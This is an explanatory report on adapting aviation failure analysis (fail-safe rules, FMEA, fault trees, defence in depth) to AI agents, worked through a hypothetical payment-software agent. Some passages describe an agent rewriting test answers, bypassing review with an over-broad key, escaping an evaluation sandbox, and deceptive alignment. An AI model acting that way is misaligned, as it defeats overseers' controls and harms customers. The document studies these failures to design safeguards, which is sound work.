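# Aviation failure analysis applied to AI safety and security

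## How aviation analyses failure before it happens

Aviation failure analysis is a set of methods for working out, before an aircraft carries passengers, how its systems could fail, how each failure would affect the people on board, and whether there are enough safeguards to prevent a crash. Manufacturers must do this work to get a large aircraft certified. People who work on AI safety and security have begun to take an interest in these methods because AI systems now take actions through software tools, and the companies that deploy them face the related problem of preventing serious harm when some part eventually fails. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue for borrowing from aviation failure analysis. Both specialise in critical systems such as flight controls, and they describe themselves as outsiders to AI.

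The central US rule is section 25.1309 of the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) standards for large aircraft. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) gave the section its current wording, which took effect on 26 September 2024. The earlier criteria dated from 1970, when an aircraft's systems were far less integrated, and they allowed the FAA to certify an aircraft in which a hidden failure plus one more failure could cause a catastrophe. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), also known as advisory circular 25.1309-1B, gives manufacturers one accepted way of meeting the rule.

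### The fail-safe rule

The circular starts from the fail-safe design concept. Engineers must assume that any single element, component or connection will fail during any one flight, however improbable that is, and the failure must not be catastrophic. They should also consider further failures on the same flight, including ones that nobody has noticed.

Under the binding rule, a catastrophe must be extremely improbable and "must not result from a single failure". A manufacturer therefore cannot meet the rule just by showing that a part almost never fails. The FAA lets engineers disregard a failure only if any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree that it simply would not occur, and they may not use probability calculations to make that case. Separate rules cover a few events, such as an engine rotor that bursts through its casing.

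The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, show why the rule is needed. Flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down based on readings from a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a typical but egregious case of failing to deal properly with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in that sensor.

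### Failures, errors and single failures

The FAA gives several everyday words narrow meanings. A *failure* is an occurrence after which a component no longer works as intended. For the same sensor, this may be a loss of function (it sends nothing) or a malfunction (it sends a wrong angle). A *failure mode* is a specific way of failing, such as sending nothing, freezing on one reading or reading ten degrees too high. A *failure condition* is a state of the whole aircraft that one or more failures or errors cause or help to cause. It includes the effects on the aircraft and on people, given the phase of flight, the weather and other outside events. For example, if a wrong reading makes the nose pitch down by itself just after take-off, that is a failure condition. The same reading while the aircraft stands at the gate leads to a much milder one.

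An *error* is a mistake somebody makes in the requirements, design or implementation, or later in flying or maintaining the aircraft. Errors can cause failures or make their effects worse, but an error is not a failure. The sensor's wrong reading was a failure, whereas letting software act on a single sensor was an error.

Engineers treat hardware failures and mistakes differently. They can estimate hardware failure rates from service records, and a spare part helps when something fails. Mistakes have no such rate, and the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify the errors of pilots and mechanics. It handles mistakes in complex designs through *development assurance*, which means planned, systematic checking that becomes more rigorous as the possible consequences become more severe. A spare does not help against a design mistake if it has the same design.

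These words have different meanings in computing. *Model-Based Safety Analysis* (Joshi, Heimdahl and colleagues, 2006) follows the usual computing convention, in which a *fault* is the cause, an *error* is the wrong internal state it produces, and a *failure* occurs when that state reaches the user as wrong service. In this sense, a running program can contain an error with no person involved. From here on, this report follows the FAA's usage, in which the programmer makes the error.

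A *latent failure* is one that nobody detects and no indicator shows when it occurs. For example, if a standby pump seizes, every flight goes normally until the main pump stops. *Redundancy* is having more than one independent way to perform the same function. The FAA defines a *single failure* as any failure, or any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent of each other. Two sensors that ice up in the same cloud therefore count as one failure, as do two computers that run the same faulty program. If independence is plausible but not shown, engineers have to treat the whole set as one event, assume that it will happen, and keep it from being catastrophic.

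### Five classes of severity

"Catastrophic" also has a fixed meaning. The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes and tolerates each class less often as the harm grows.

| Class | Effect | Tolerated frequency |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most, and no extra work for the pilots | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the pilots, or some discomfort | Probable: once or more in the life of each aircraft |
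| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work for the pilots, or physical distress, possibly with injuries | Remote: not on every aircraft, but perhaps several times across a number of aircraft of the type |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, pilots too overloaded to be reliable, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the pilots | Extremely remote: perhaps a few times in the life of all aircraft of the type |
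| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable: never expected in the life of all aircraft of the type |

The FAA attaches numerical ranges to the frequency words to aid judgement. As the middle column shows, a condition can be classed as hazardous without hurting anybody if it leaves the pilots with more than they can handle, because the pilots are among the aircraft's remaining protections.

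### The order of work

Engineers start with a *functional hazard assessment*, before there is much of a design to analyse. They list what the aircraft and each of its systems has to do, and ask what would happen if each function were lost or went wrong. For the function "slow the aircraft on the runway", they would consider no braking, braking on one side only, and brakes that come on during take-off. How the brakes work internally matters little at this stage. Engineers assign a severity class to the effects of each failure. They also consider functions in combination, because several minor or major conditions can add up to a hazardous one.

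The class then determines how much analysis a condition needs. For a minor condition, an appraisal of the design and its installation is usually enough. A catastrophic condition normally requires a detailed analysis that combines calculation with engineering judgement.

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) works from the bottom up. Engineers write down how each part could fail, then trace the effects upward to the system and the aircraft. They can no longer do this for every part of modern electronics, so they often list the ways in which a unit's *function* can fail instead. They make up for the lost detail with pessimistic assumptions, for example that every failure mode leads to the bad outcome. The list of functional failures can be short even for a complex system. In the FAA's example, a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind, may have very complex software,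 but its potential failures come down to false alerts, misleading information and no prediction at all.

*Fault tree analysis* works in the opposite direction, starting from one failure condition and asking which failures, alone or in combination, would cause it. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic systems, either of which can work the brakes, but both act through one selector valve. The tree for "no braking on landing" has two branches: the valve jams, *or* system A fails *and* system B fails. Engineers call the smallest sets of events that are enough to cause the condition *minimal cut sets*. Here they are {valve} and {A, B}. Because the valve alone can cause the condition, the design breaks the fail-safe rule and must be changed, however reliable the valve has been. {A, B} is acceptable only if the two systems fail independently. A mechanic who fills both with the wrong fluid, for example,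 disables both with one mistake. Engineers therefore finish by looking for shared causes, such as a fire where both pipes run or a mistake in a common specification.

Engineers can use each analysis to correct the other. An FMEA typically covers only the dominant ways parts fail. A fault tree can show where an obscure failure mode, such as an intermittent short circuit that also stops the monitor from detecting it, would do the most damage. Engineers update the analysis as the design changes. They assess the proposed design, then the finished one, and finally consider all the system assessments together for the whole aircraft. SAE International's *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), an industry standard first published in 1996, describes each method in detail.

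These analyses depend on engineers' judgement. Joshi and colleagues observed that different safety engineers, given the same system, often draw fault trees that differ in substance, and that the final tree emerges from review and consensus. Judgement seems to fail when somebody has to establish that the safety requirements deal with all the hazards, the step to which investigators have traced the accidents of modern aircraft. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, none of these accidents has come from a failure of *verification*, the later step in which engineers check that the system and its specification meet the safety requirements.

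### Eleven ways to make a design fail-safe

When the analysis turns up an unacceptable path from failure to catastrophe, designers have a repertoire to draw on. The FAA lists eleven techniques, which fall into groups by what they do:

- Two make failures rarer: designed integrity and quality, including limits on how long a part may stay in service, and proven reliability, so that several independent failures are unlikely on one flight.
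- Redundancy keeps the function going after a failure, and isolation keeps one part's failure from causing another's.
- Three bring failures to light and get people to respond: indicators that announce a failure, procedures for the crew to follow afterwards, and *checkability*, the ability to inspect a part's condition.
- Two limit the damage. Designers can cap the effect of a failure, or give it a path along which it does the least harm.
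- The last two allow for ignorance and human weakness: safety margins for conditions that nobody foresaw, and tolerance of foreseeable errors in design, testing, manufacture, operation and maintenance.

Designs usually need two or more of these techniques. Only the first group is meant to prevent parts from failing, and most of the list concerns what happens after something has gone wrong.

### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

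Outside aviation, combining protections in this way is usually called *defence in depth*. It uses several different protections, such as a smoke detector, a fire extinguisher and a fireproof wall, arranged so that the system stays safe even if some of them fail. Redundancy instead provides the same function more than once, as two hydraulic systems for the brakes do.

The phrase "defence in depth" comes from the First World War. Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces its history in the NRC's *Defense in Depth*. French and German armies dug deep systems of connected trenches and strong points so that an enemy who broke the front line could still be stopped behind it. During the Second World War, the engineers of the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, borrowed the military language and set up "lines of defense": trained operators, sealed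 fuel rods, shielding walls, and backup cooling and power. The final one, the "last ditch" device, would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators' lives. In a 1957 report that the NRC (2016) quotes, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) argued that even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public unless two more lines of defence failed. The term "defence in depth" seems to have entered nuclear work in 1958, and the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, applied it to civilian reactors in 1965.

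The NRC's glossary entry *Defense-in-depth* gives the aim as not relying exclusively on any single layer, "no matter how robust". That is close to the fail-safe rule, and Bloomfield and Rushby treat aviation's ban on catastrophic single faults as a requirement for defence in depth. The term is looser than the FAA's vocabulary, though. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues concede in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (2016) that people have not always used or defined the term consistently, even within nuclear safety.

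Most people know the idea through the psychologist James Reason's comparison of a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, which appears in *Human error*, an article for doctors (Reason, 2000). Every slice has holes, but unlike the holes in real cheese, these keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, but an accident becomes possible when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through.

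*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the Swiss cheese picture to both nuclear engineering and aviation. One evening in 1987, John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew overlapping layers on a paper napkin in a pub, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, then head of Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, suggested the cheese in the early 1990s.

Reason gives two sources for the holes. *Active failures* are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system or patient, such as pilots and nurses. *Latent conditions*, such as understaffing, unworkable rules or alarms that nobody trusts, result from decisions by designers, managers and writers of procedures, and may lie dormant for years. The FAA uses similar terms differently. It would class most of Reason's active failures as errors, and its latent failures always involve a failed part, whereas Reason's latent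 conditions need not.

The model has been criticised, and some of the criticism is deserved. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson objects that it assumes the barriers are independent and leaves the alignment of the holes partly to chance. Others find it too vague to apply because it gives no method for finding the slices or holes in a real organisation. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a 2005 survey of health professionals who already used the model, in which only 30% recognised an active error as one of the holes and few thought of adding a barrier to make the system safer. Reason replied that no experiment could refute the model and that it was never meant to be scientific in that sense, which seems a fair account of its value. The model explains why people stack protections, and it has helped to turn attention from the person who slipped to the system around that person, but it can't be used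 to judge whether a particular stack is safe. For that, somebody has to show that the holes do not line up for a common reason. Leveson's objection points to this requirement, and the FAA's definition of a single failure supplies it.

### An AI agent that changes payment software

Applying these methods to AI requires first deciding what corresponds to the aircraft. The *base model*, the trained model on which a developer builds one or more products, is the wrong choice. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that safety is a property of a system in its surroundings, because the hazards lie in those surroundings. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a function in a specific aircraft. A general-purpose base model has no fixed surroundings, so its developer can hardly carry out the early steps of the analysis. The later steps are also difficult, because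 nobody has strong knowledge of how a learned system works in a given case.

The analysis requires a particular deployment, so this example uses an invented but ordinary one. A company that takes card payments for online shops uses an *agent* to write and deploy changes to its payment software. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, usually over many steps. An employee files a request, for instance to support a new currency. The agent reads the request and the existing code, writes the change and submits it for release.

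The agent has four *safeguards*, which are protections that people place around an AI system. A reviewer model, which is a second AI system, reads the change and passes or rejects it. Automatic tests run sample payments through the changed software and compare the results with known correct answers. A permission gate, which is conventional software, holds the keys to the live payment system and releases nothing until the change has passed the review and the tests and a human approver has agreed to it. The human approver is an engineer who sees the change, the reviewer's verdict and the test results.

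Here too, the analysis starts with the functions. The software must move the right amount, once, to the right account, and keep card details secret. The company has to write its own severity scale because the FAA's worst class is defined by deaths. It might rate a wrong currency symbol on a receipt as minor, a day without payments as major, and the permanent loss of large sums from customers' accounts as catastrophic.

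The vocabulary then applies fairly directly. If an agent deletes a check for duplicate payments, that malfunction is a failure, and charging thousands of customers twice is the failure condition. An approver who clicks "yes" without reading has made an error. A test system that stopped running its tests last week but still reports success has a latent failure. Two reviewer models would add redundancy if they were independent. The reviewer, the tests, the gate and the approver together provide defence in depth.

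Suppose the reviewer runs on the same base model as the agent. If the agent misunderstands a rule about refunds, the reviewer may well misunderstand it in the same way, because both had the same training. Unless the company can show that the two fail independently, the FAA's definition counts the agent's mistake and the reviewer's failure to catch it as a single failure. The company must assume that this failure will happen, so the tests, the gate and the approver have to prevent the catastrophe without the reviewer.

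## Failure mode and effects analysis of an AI system

The payment company has already found one weak point, the reviewer that shares the agent's base model. To look for others, it can go through the whole system part by part with a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Military engineers developed the method in the 1950s, and aerospace firms, carmakers and other manufacturers later adopted it. *An Intelligent Framework for Implementing AIAG–VDA FMEA and Action Priority (AP) Assessment* (Oancea, Ionescu et al., 2026) sets out the seven steps that carmakers now follow. A team decides what to analyse (planning), divides it into parts (structure analysis), states what each part is for (function analysis), works out how each could fail (failure analysis), ranks the failures (risk analysis), acts on the worst ones (optimisation) and keeps the record current (documentation).

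The analysis produces a worksheet, but its purpose is to improve the design. SAE's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026) describes FMEA as a living process that should result in better designs, "not forms or databases that are filled out". The standard has separate versions of the method for product design, software, maintenance and manufacturing processes.

### Boundary, parts and functions

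The company first draws a boundary, which here runs from the employee's request to the changed software on the live payment system. The boundary includes the agent, its four safeguards and its tools, including one that searches for company documents. It excludes the banks at the other end of each payment and the training of the base model, which the company buys ready-made. Events outside the boundary can still cause failures inside it, so the company lists them in the worksheet as causes.

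Next the team writes down the function of each part, and the wording determines what counts as a failure. Returning last year's refund policy is a failure if the search tool's function is "give the agent the rules in force today", but not if it is "find documents that match the agent's question". Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a similar case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it. The technician then does the wrong thing, although no single component appears to have failed.

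With the functions written down, the team asks how each could go wrong. Quality Digest gives the usual prompts: loss of function, partial function, degraded function, intermittent function and unintended function. For the reviewer model, these might be:

- It returns no verdict.
- It checks only the first file of a change.
- It misses more mistakes as changes get longer.
- It rejects a change on one run and passes the same change on the next.
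- It rewrites code that it should only judge.

For each failure mode, the team then looks for a cause one level down and an effect one level up. For example, the test system might report success without running any tests because a script treats an empty result as a pass. One level up, the gate then releases an untested change. The team keeps tracing effects upward until it reaches the effects on people, so worksheets list the local effect and the final effect separately.

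### Six rows for the payment agent

These rows are illustrative, and a full worksheet would have many more.

| Part and function | Failure mode | Possible cause | Local effect | Final effect | Detection and controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document search: give the agent the rules in force | Returns a superseded refund policy | Nobody removed the old page | The agent writes code for the old policy | Some customers get refunds that are too small | Complaints; tests, if somebody has updated the expected answers. Control: expiry dates on policy pages |
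| Agent, writing code: change only what the request requires | Deletes the check for duplicate payments | Unknown; perhaps an ambiguous request | The new code accepts the same payment twice | Thousands of customers pay twice | Reviewer, tests, approver. Control: a conventional program that flags every deleted check |
| Agent, using tools: run the tests | Calls the tool that rewrites the expected answers | Two tools have similar names | The tests now treat wrong amounts as correct | Customers pay wrong amounts until somebody notices | Log of tool calls. Control: take the rewriting tool away from the agent |
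| Reviewer model: reject faulty changes | Approves a bad change | It misreads a rule in the same way as the agent | The change goes forward with a clean verdict | Whatever harm the bad change does | Faulty changes that staff plant to see whether it catches them. Control: a reviewer with a different base model |
| Automatic tests: compare sample payments with known answers | Report success without running | A script treats an empty result as a pass | The gate relies on a check that never happened | Wrong amounts reach customers | No sign in normal use. Control: the gate requires a minimum count of completed tests |
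| Permission gate: keep the agent out of the live system | Gives the agent a key that also opens the live system | An engineer widened the key during an outage and forgot to narrow it | The agent can act without review, tests or approval | One wrong command could permanently lose customers' money | Nightly list of every key and what it opens. Control: keys that expire within an hour |

The team traces effects because a failure can look minor on its own. The local effect of the wrong tool call, for example, is to disable a safeguard, and anyone who rated the row without following that effect upward would probably rate it too low.

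In the last row, the engineer made an error in the FAA's sense by forgetting to narrow the key, and the failure is that the gate no longer keeps the agent out. Approving a change without reading it is also an error, so the approver has no row. A complete analysis would still have to account for that error, because the approver is a control for the failures in other rows.

### The risk priority number

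A real worksheet can run to hundreds of rows, and the team can't work on all of them at once. The traditional way to choose is to score each row from 1 to 10 for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D), and multiply the scores. The product is the *risk priority number*, or RPN:

RPN = S × O × D

A higher score is worse on all three scales, so a 10 for detection means that the present controls will almost certainly miss the failure. On the severity scale in Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, a customer would probably not notice a failure scored 1, would find a 2 or 3 slightly annoying, and would be dissatisfied or uncomfortable at 4 to 6. At 7 or 8, the product may not work at all.

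Suppose the company gives the over-broad key a severity of 10, because the loss could be permanent. It scores occurrence at 2, because engineers rarely widen keys, and detection at 3, because the nightly list should show the mistake. The RPN is 10 × 2 × 3 = 60. The superseded refund policy gets a 5 for severity, a 5 for occurrence and a 4 for detection, so its RPN is 5 × 5 × 4 = 100. A team that fixes failures in order of RPN will fix the refund policy before the over-broad key, even though the key is the failure that could ruin customers.

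This problem comes from multiplying the scores, which are only ranks, like places in a race. Multiplication treats a severity of 10 as twice as bad as a 5, but on the company's own scale a 5 is a refund that somebody has to correct and a 10 is a loss that nobody can make good. It also means that halving the detection score lowers the RPN as much as halving the severity score. Oancea and colleagues report a related complaint from earlier research, that different combinations of scores give the same RPN although the risks are not equivalent.

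Teams knew about this weakness long ago and worked around it. *FMEA* (1997), a quick reference guide, has teams single out failure modes with a severity of 9 or 10 for action, and ranks improving detection last, after removing causes and making them less frequent. Teams recalculate the RPN after acting, but the severity score will probably stay the same unless they have eliminated the failure mode.

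### Action Priority, and how aviation ranks

In 2019 the US Automotive Industry Action Group and the German carmakers' association VDA replaced the RPN in their joint handbook with *Action Priority*. The team still scores severity, occurrence and detection, but then looks up the combination in a table that assigns a priority of High, Medium or Low. The table gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. According to Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a software vendor's guide, when the rating is High the team must either recommend better controls or document why the current ones are acceptable.

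The change only partly fixes the ranking in this example. The handbook's table rates both the over-broad key (10, 2, 3) and the old refund policy (5, 5, 4) as Low. The catastrophic row no longer ranks below the other, but it doesn't rank first either, because the mistake is rare and the nightly check is good. If the nightly list stopped working and the team scored detection at 8 for both rows, the RPNs would be 160 and 200, still in the wrong order, but Action Priority would rate the key High and the refund policy Medium.

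Oancea and colleagues followed one such analysis of a laser-cutting process at a car-parts factory. At first, 67% of the failure modes were rated Low, 29% Medium and 4% High. All were rated Low after the team introduced measures such as standard cutting parameters, automatic checks and regular visual inspection. The ratings rest on experts' judgement, so the reported improvement depends on how reliably the failure modes were rescored.

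Aviation and defence engineers rank failures differently. Under the US military standard MIL-STD-1629, for which PTC's *FMEA templates* provide worksheets, they classify each failure by severity alone or by severity and probability together, without multiplying by a detection score. The FAA is stricter still, because its fail-safe rule does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

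An aviation engineer would therefore start from the severity of the over-broad key and ask what else has to go wrong before customers lose money. One bad command would be enough, because the key lets the agent bypass the reviewer, the tests and the approver, and nothing else protects the live accounts from its mistakes. That calls for a redesign whatever the RPN is. For instance, the company could keep the live system on a network that the agent's machine cannot reach.

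### AI-FMEA: four levels of failure

The worksheet above follows the traditional method closely. Pan and colleagues, who are reliability engineers, ask how far that method and its relatives have to change for AI. Their *AI-FMEA* sorts failures into four levels:

- Level 1, technical components. The model, its data, the document search or the underlying software gives a wrong result. The old refund policy starts here.
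- Level 2, the operational loop. An agent repeatedly takes in information, decides and acts. Each output may look plausible, yet the agent picks the wrong tool, relies on stale memory, skips a check or keeps retrying without limit. The call that rewrites the expected answers belongs here.
- Level 3, the agent's conduct. Its actions go beyond what people have authorised, or violate requirements such as privacy and honesty. The agent reaches this level if it uses the over-broad key.
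- Level 4, the network and its governance. Several agents depend on one another, pass on poor summaries or fail together, or the people in charge have set up weak oversight. A reviewer that shares the agent's blind spots is an example.

One incident can involve all four levels. In cybersecurity evaluations that Pan and colleagues cite, an agent found a way out of its test environment (level 1), continued past the intended limits (level 2), affected real systems without permission (level 3) and exposed weak oversight of the evaluation (level 4). The levels therefore work better as prompts for analysts than as mutually exclusive categories. Remedies also differ by level. Better source checking addresses a level 1 failure, while narrow permissions and a gate that the agent cannot waive address a level 3 failure. Pan and colleagues advise companies to specify an agent's work as carefully as a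 junior operator's, but to restrict its authority as they would an untrusted software account's.

The worksheet has twelve rows, from drift in the data to agents that escape an evaluation. For unsafe actions, the causes include ambiguous operating procedures, excess permissions and a mistaken target. The signals include attempts to read credentials or run destructive commands, and the controls include an independent gate and a way to undo the action. The worksheet has no columns for effects or severity. That is reasonable in a general table, because the effects depend on where a company uses the system, but it means each company has to analyze the effects itself.

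Some of the definitions are also new. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the model reached it through unsound reasoning, and a refusal to answer as a success if the model lacked the evidence. The first rule is hard to apply because, as they acknowledge, the reasoning a model writes out may be an explanation made up afterwards. A reviewer who checks the written steps may therefore not be checking what produced the answer.

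FMEA is one of several established methods they carry over. The table below lists the changes they describe for each. FRACAS, in the second row, stands for failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, a procedure for recording failures in use and fixing their causes.

| Established method | Use for AI | What engineers must reinterpret |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability over time | The chance that the system does its job for a stated period under stated conditions | The job includes reasoning, tool calls, document retrieval and coordination |
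| FMEA and FRACAS | Failure modes at four levels; incident records with corrective action | Failures also arise at interfaces, in memory and in conduct; incident reports need a measure of use before anyone can calculate a rate |
| Accelerated testing | Heavier use, corrupted or hostile inputs, harsher surroundings | Stress means reworded questions, unbalanced training data or planted traps, where it used to mean heat or vibration |
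| Change detection | Watching scores and errors for drift | Successive observations depend on one another, which breaks a common statistical assumption |
| Models of recurrent failures | Repeated misclassifications, module errors or handovers to a human driver | Engineers may count use in miles, task-hours or tool calls, and failures may vary more than simple models allow |
| Reliability growth | Tracking whether fixes reduce failures | Retraining, a policy change or a tighter gate counts as a repair |
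| Reliability case | A written argument with conditions, measurements and test results | The evidence expires when the model, its documents or its tools change |

The last row matters most in practice. An aircraft part keeps its failure modes as long as its design stays the same. But if the payment company switches to a new version of the base model, it has to reconsider every row that involves the agent or the reviewer, even if the rest of the system is unchanged.

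Pan and colleagues also offer a measure that could replace the RPN. They approximate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by the average severity of the violations that occur:

R ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

Here probability and severity are measurable in principle, so multiplying them makes sense. But the average is hard to estimate because, as they point out, most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. A sample of ordinary failures may contain none of the catastrophic ones that dominate the result.

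AI-FMEA remains a proposal, and none of the paper's three case studies applies the worksheet to an agent that uses tools. The case studies cover self-driving cars on public roads, an image classifier under attack, and a simulation of how perception errors spread.

### ML FMEA: analysing how people made the model

Another approach examines how the model is made. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (April 2025), treats machine learning (ML) as a manufacturing process. Several of the team work for Torc Robotics, which develops autonomous vehicles. Factories have long used *process FMEA*, in which each row covers a production step rather than a part of the product. The paper applies this method to training, on the theory that a sound process should produce a sound model.

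They divide the work into eleven steps. A team requests, collects, ingests, validates and preprocesses the data. It then trains, tunes and analyses the model. Finally it deploys the model, validates it and analyses feedback from use. For each step they list failures and known remedies:

- If data collection takes too long, a driving model may learn from the wrong season. The team should state in advance which seasons and conditions the data must cover.
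- If the final test data derive from the training data, good results mean little. The team should collect an independent set.
- If the model goes on learning after release, it may pick up behaviour that nobody has tested. Schmitt and colleagues recommend leaving such learning switched off.

Most columns of the worksheet, including the RPN, are unchanged. The template already lists some failure modes, causes and remedies, and it provides guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" to help engineers think of others. At the preprocessing step, for example, "missing" can lead engineers to consider gaps in the data, which can bias the model if the team handles them badly.

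In Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), the method's developers said that it was one tool among many and did not replace a hazard analysis of the whole vehicle. The severity scores have to come from that analysis, because nobody can tell from a data-cleaning step alone how badly a mistake in it might hurt someone.

They also gave an example of what the method might add. A model may fail because the people who labelled the images made the same mistake throughout, even though the images themselves were fine. A team that examines each step has a better chance of finding this than one that accepts the easy diagnosis that the model needs more training data. The lead presenter's favourite benefit was the more modest one that the worksheet gives a common vocabulary to developers and safety assessors, who use different terms and often talk past each other.

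At that point the method was still a concept, and Torc had been trying it on one model for several months. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) reports on its later use with autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots, and adds two steps. "Step Zero" covers defining the problem and the hazards of the whole system. A new "Step 5" covers creating *ground truth*, the answers that the model learns to reproduce, or the reward signals that replace them when a model learns by trial and error.

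Both additions fill gaps that were evident from the developers' remarks in 2025. The original steps began with requests for data, although the severity scores depended on an earlier hazard analysis. They also had no separate step for labelling, although the developers had used faulty labels as their example of a hidden cause. Users had found the traditional scales for severity, occurrence and detection ambiguous when applied to ML, so the 2026 paper provides new criteria for all three. It also matches the worksheet to the requirements of five standards on AI and vehicle safety.

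Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues call the result a proven methodology. The applications suggest that engineers can use it and that it has improved with use, but finding out whether it prevents failures would require comparing projects that used it with similar ones that did not.

Most of the method covers work that the payment company did not do, because the base model's developer collected the data and trained the model. The company can apply the last few steps, on deployment, validation and feedback, but for the earlier ones it depends on what the developer is willing to disclose.

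### Ranking the failures of a running system

Engineers usually do an FMEA before release. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, use it afterwards to decide which of a running system's failures people should look at. They tested an early-stage set of AI agents on an audit task, checking whether a company has recorded all its bills and other late events. They ran the system 220 times on 120 invented bundles of documents, some with planted errors.

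The method weighs the severity and probability of each failure the monitors flagged, along with the breadth and duration of its effects. It leaves out detection because the monitors have already detected the failure. Boston and colleagues took four severity levels from a US military safety standard and attached a response to each. People must look at catastrophic and critical failures, and they sample marginal ones from time to time. Software handles negligible ones.

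Fixed rules sent 10,210 marginal findings to automatic tracking and 243 critical ones to people, which cut the number of findings people would have to review by a factor of 43. This reduction doesn't establish that the 10,210 findings were safe to set aside.

The more useful result was that the monitors could not tell the runs with planted errors from the clean runs. The system's parts were not yet properly connected, and these defects hid the mistakes that the monitors were supposed to find. The payment company might give the duplicate-payment row a detection score of 2, meaning that errors are likely to be caught, because the reviewer, the tests and the approver all check the agent's work. If the reviewer's verdicts never reach the gate, or the approver sees last week's test results, the true score is much worse, and so are the scores of other rows that rely on the same controls. Boston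 and colleagues tested one system with invented documents, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Still, a company would do well to check the connections between its safeguards before it scores anything.

### What practitioners made of it

Some AI companies had considered methods like this earlier. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of ML: 11 researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers. The interviews took place between June and August 2022, and most lasted about an hour. The interviewer first asked how participants assessed risks, then spent about five minutes explaining FMEA with the example of a car tyre and ten minutes discussing it. The interviews also covered System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding unsafe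 interactions instead of failed parts.

Participants liked the structure of FMEA, and several saw it as an orderly version of their existing mixture of brainstorming, literature surveys and tests designed for each project. They easily named failure modes, such as a chatbot that gives worse answers to people from poorer postcodes, but were much less sure that they could list all of them. They also wanted guidance on whether to count harm to the company, the user or society.

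Participants also worried about scoring. One research scientist said that with some future risks "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". Participants also asked how FMEA could work for a system with no defined use, such as a large language model. The payment company avoids this difficulty by analysing one deployment.

The largest obstacles came mostly from the organizations rather than the method. Product teams earn credit for launching products, and participants said risk work could look like a delay. Some reviews were optional. The team that found a problem often had no power to fix it, and responsibility for a shared dataset wasn't always clear. One product manager thought the methods were so far from the existing engineering culture that companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person".

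The study is a weak test of acceptance. The participants were not safety engineers, they were reacting to a short introduction, and only two of them built systems for a living. People whose job is to assess risks are also likely to welcome a tool for doing so. The paper's description of FMEA mistakenly has the detection score rise as detection becomes more likely, so a failure that everyone would notice gets a higher RPN than one that nobody would. The evidence on obstacles seems stronger than the evidence of approval, because participants were describing their own workplaces rather than a method they had just learned about.

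### A model has no parts list

One participant, a research scientist, raised a more basic problem. An FMEA divides a system into functions, but in a large model the functions are spread through the network, and "the boundaries are not there anymore". Drawing on industrial experience at Siemens, Zeller also argues in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* that AI is hard to divide into blocks that people can understand.

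An engineer analysing a hydraulic valve can look up the ways valves fail, such as jamming, leaking or sticking half open, and service records give some idea of how often. A trained model has parts in a sense, namely layers and billions of numerical weights, but no handbook lists what happens to payment software when some of those weights are wrong. The rule that causes lie one level down therefore doesn't help once the analysis reaches the model, so the worksheet above lists the cause of the deleted check as "unknown".

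Each AI version of FMEA avoids this problem by analysing something else. A course at Carnegie Mellon University teaches students to treat the whole model as one unreliable component and to design the rest of the system to cope with its mistakes. Schmitt and colleagues analyse the steps people took to make the model. Pan and colleagues list kinds of behaviour, such as unsupported claims and overconfidence.

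The substitution can go too far. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) illustrates FMEA with a row whose component is a training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its outputs. The failure mode is *deceptive alignment*, in which the model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The listed cause is that training rewards outputs that trick the reviewers, and the effect is harmful actions that nobody asked for. An extension of the example rates severity as catastrophic, occurrence as low but not zero, and detection as extremely low, because successful deception is not obvious. The row describes the worry clearly, but its ratings follow from the definition of deception rather than from service records or inspections, and they give an engineer little to act on.

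Aviation engineers already list behaviours instead of broken parts when they analyse complex electronics. The list for the FAA's windshear predictor is short because the device has few outputs. The reviewer model's list is also short as long as the gate accepts only "pass" or "reject" from it. The model can wrongly pass a change, wrongly reject one or give no verdict, and the team can plan for all three without knowing anything about the model's weights.

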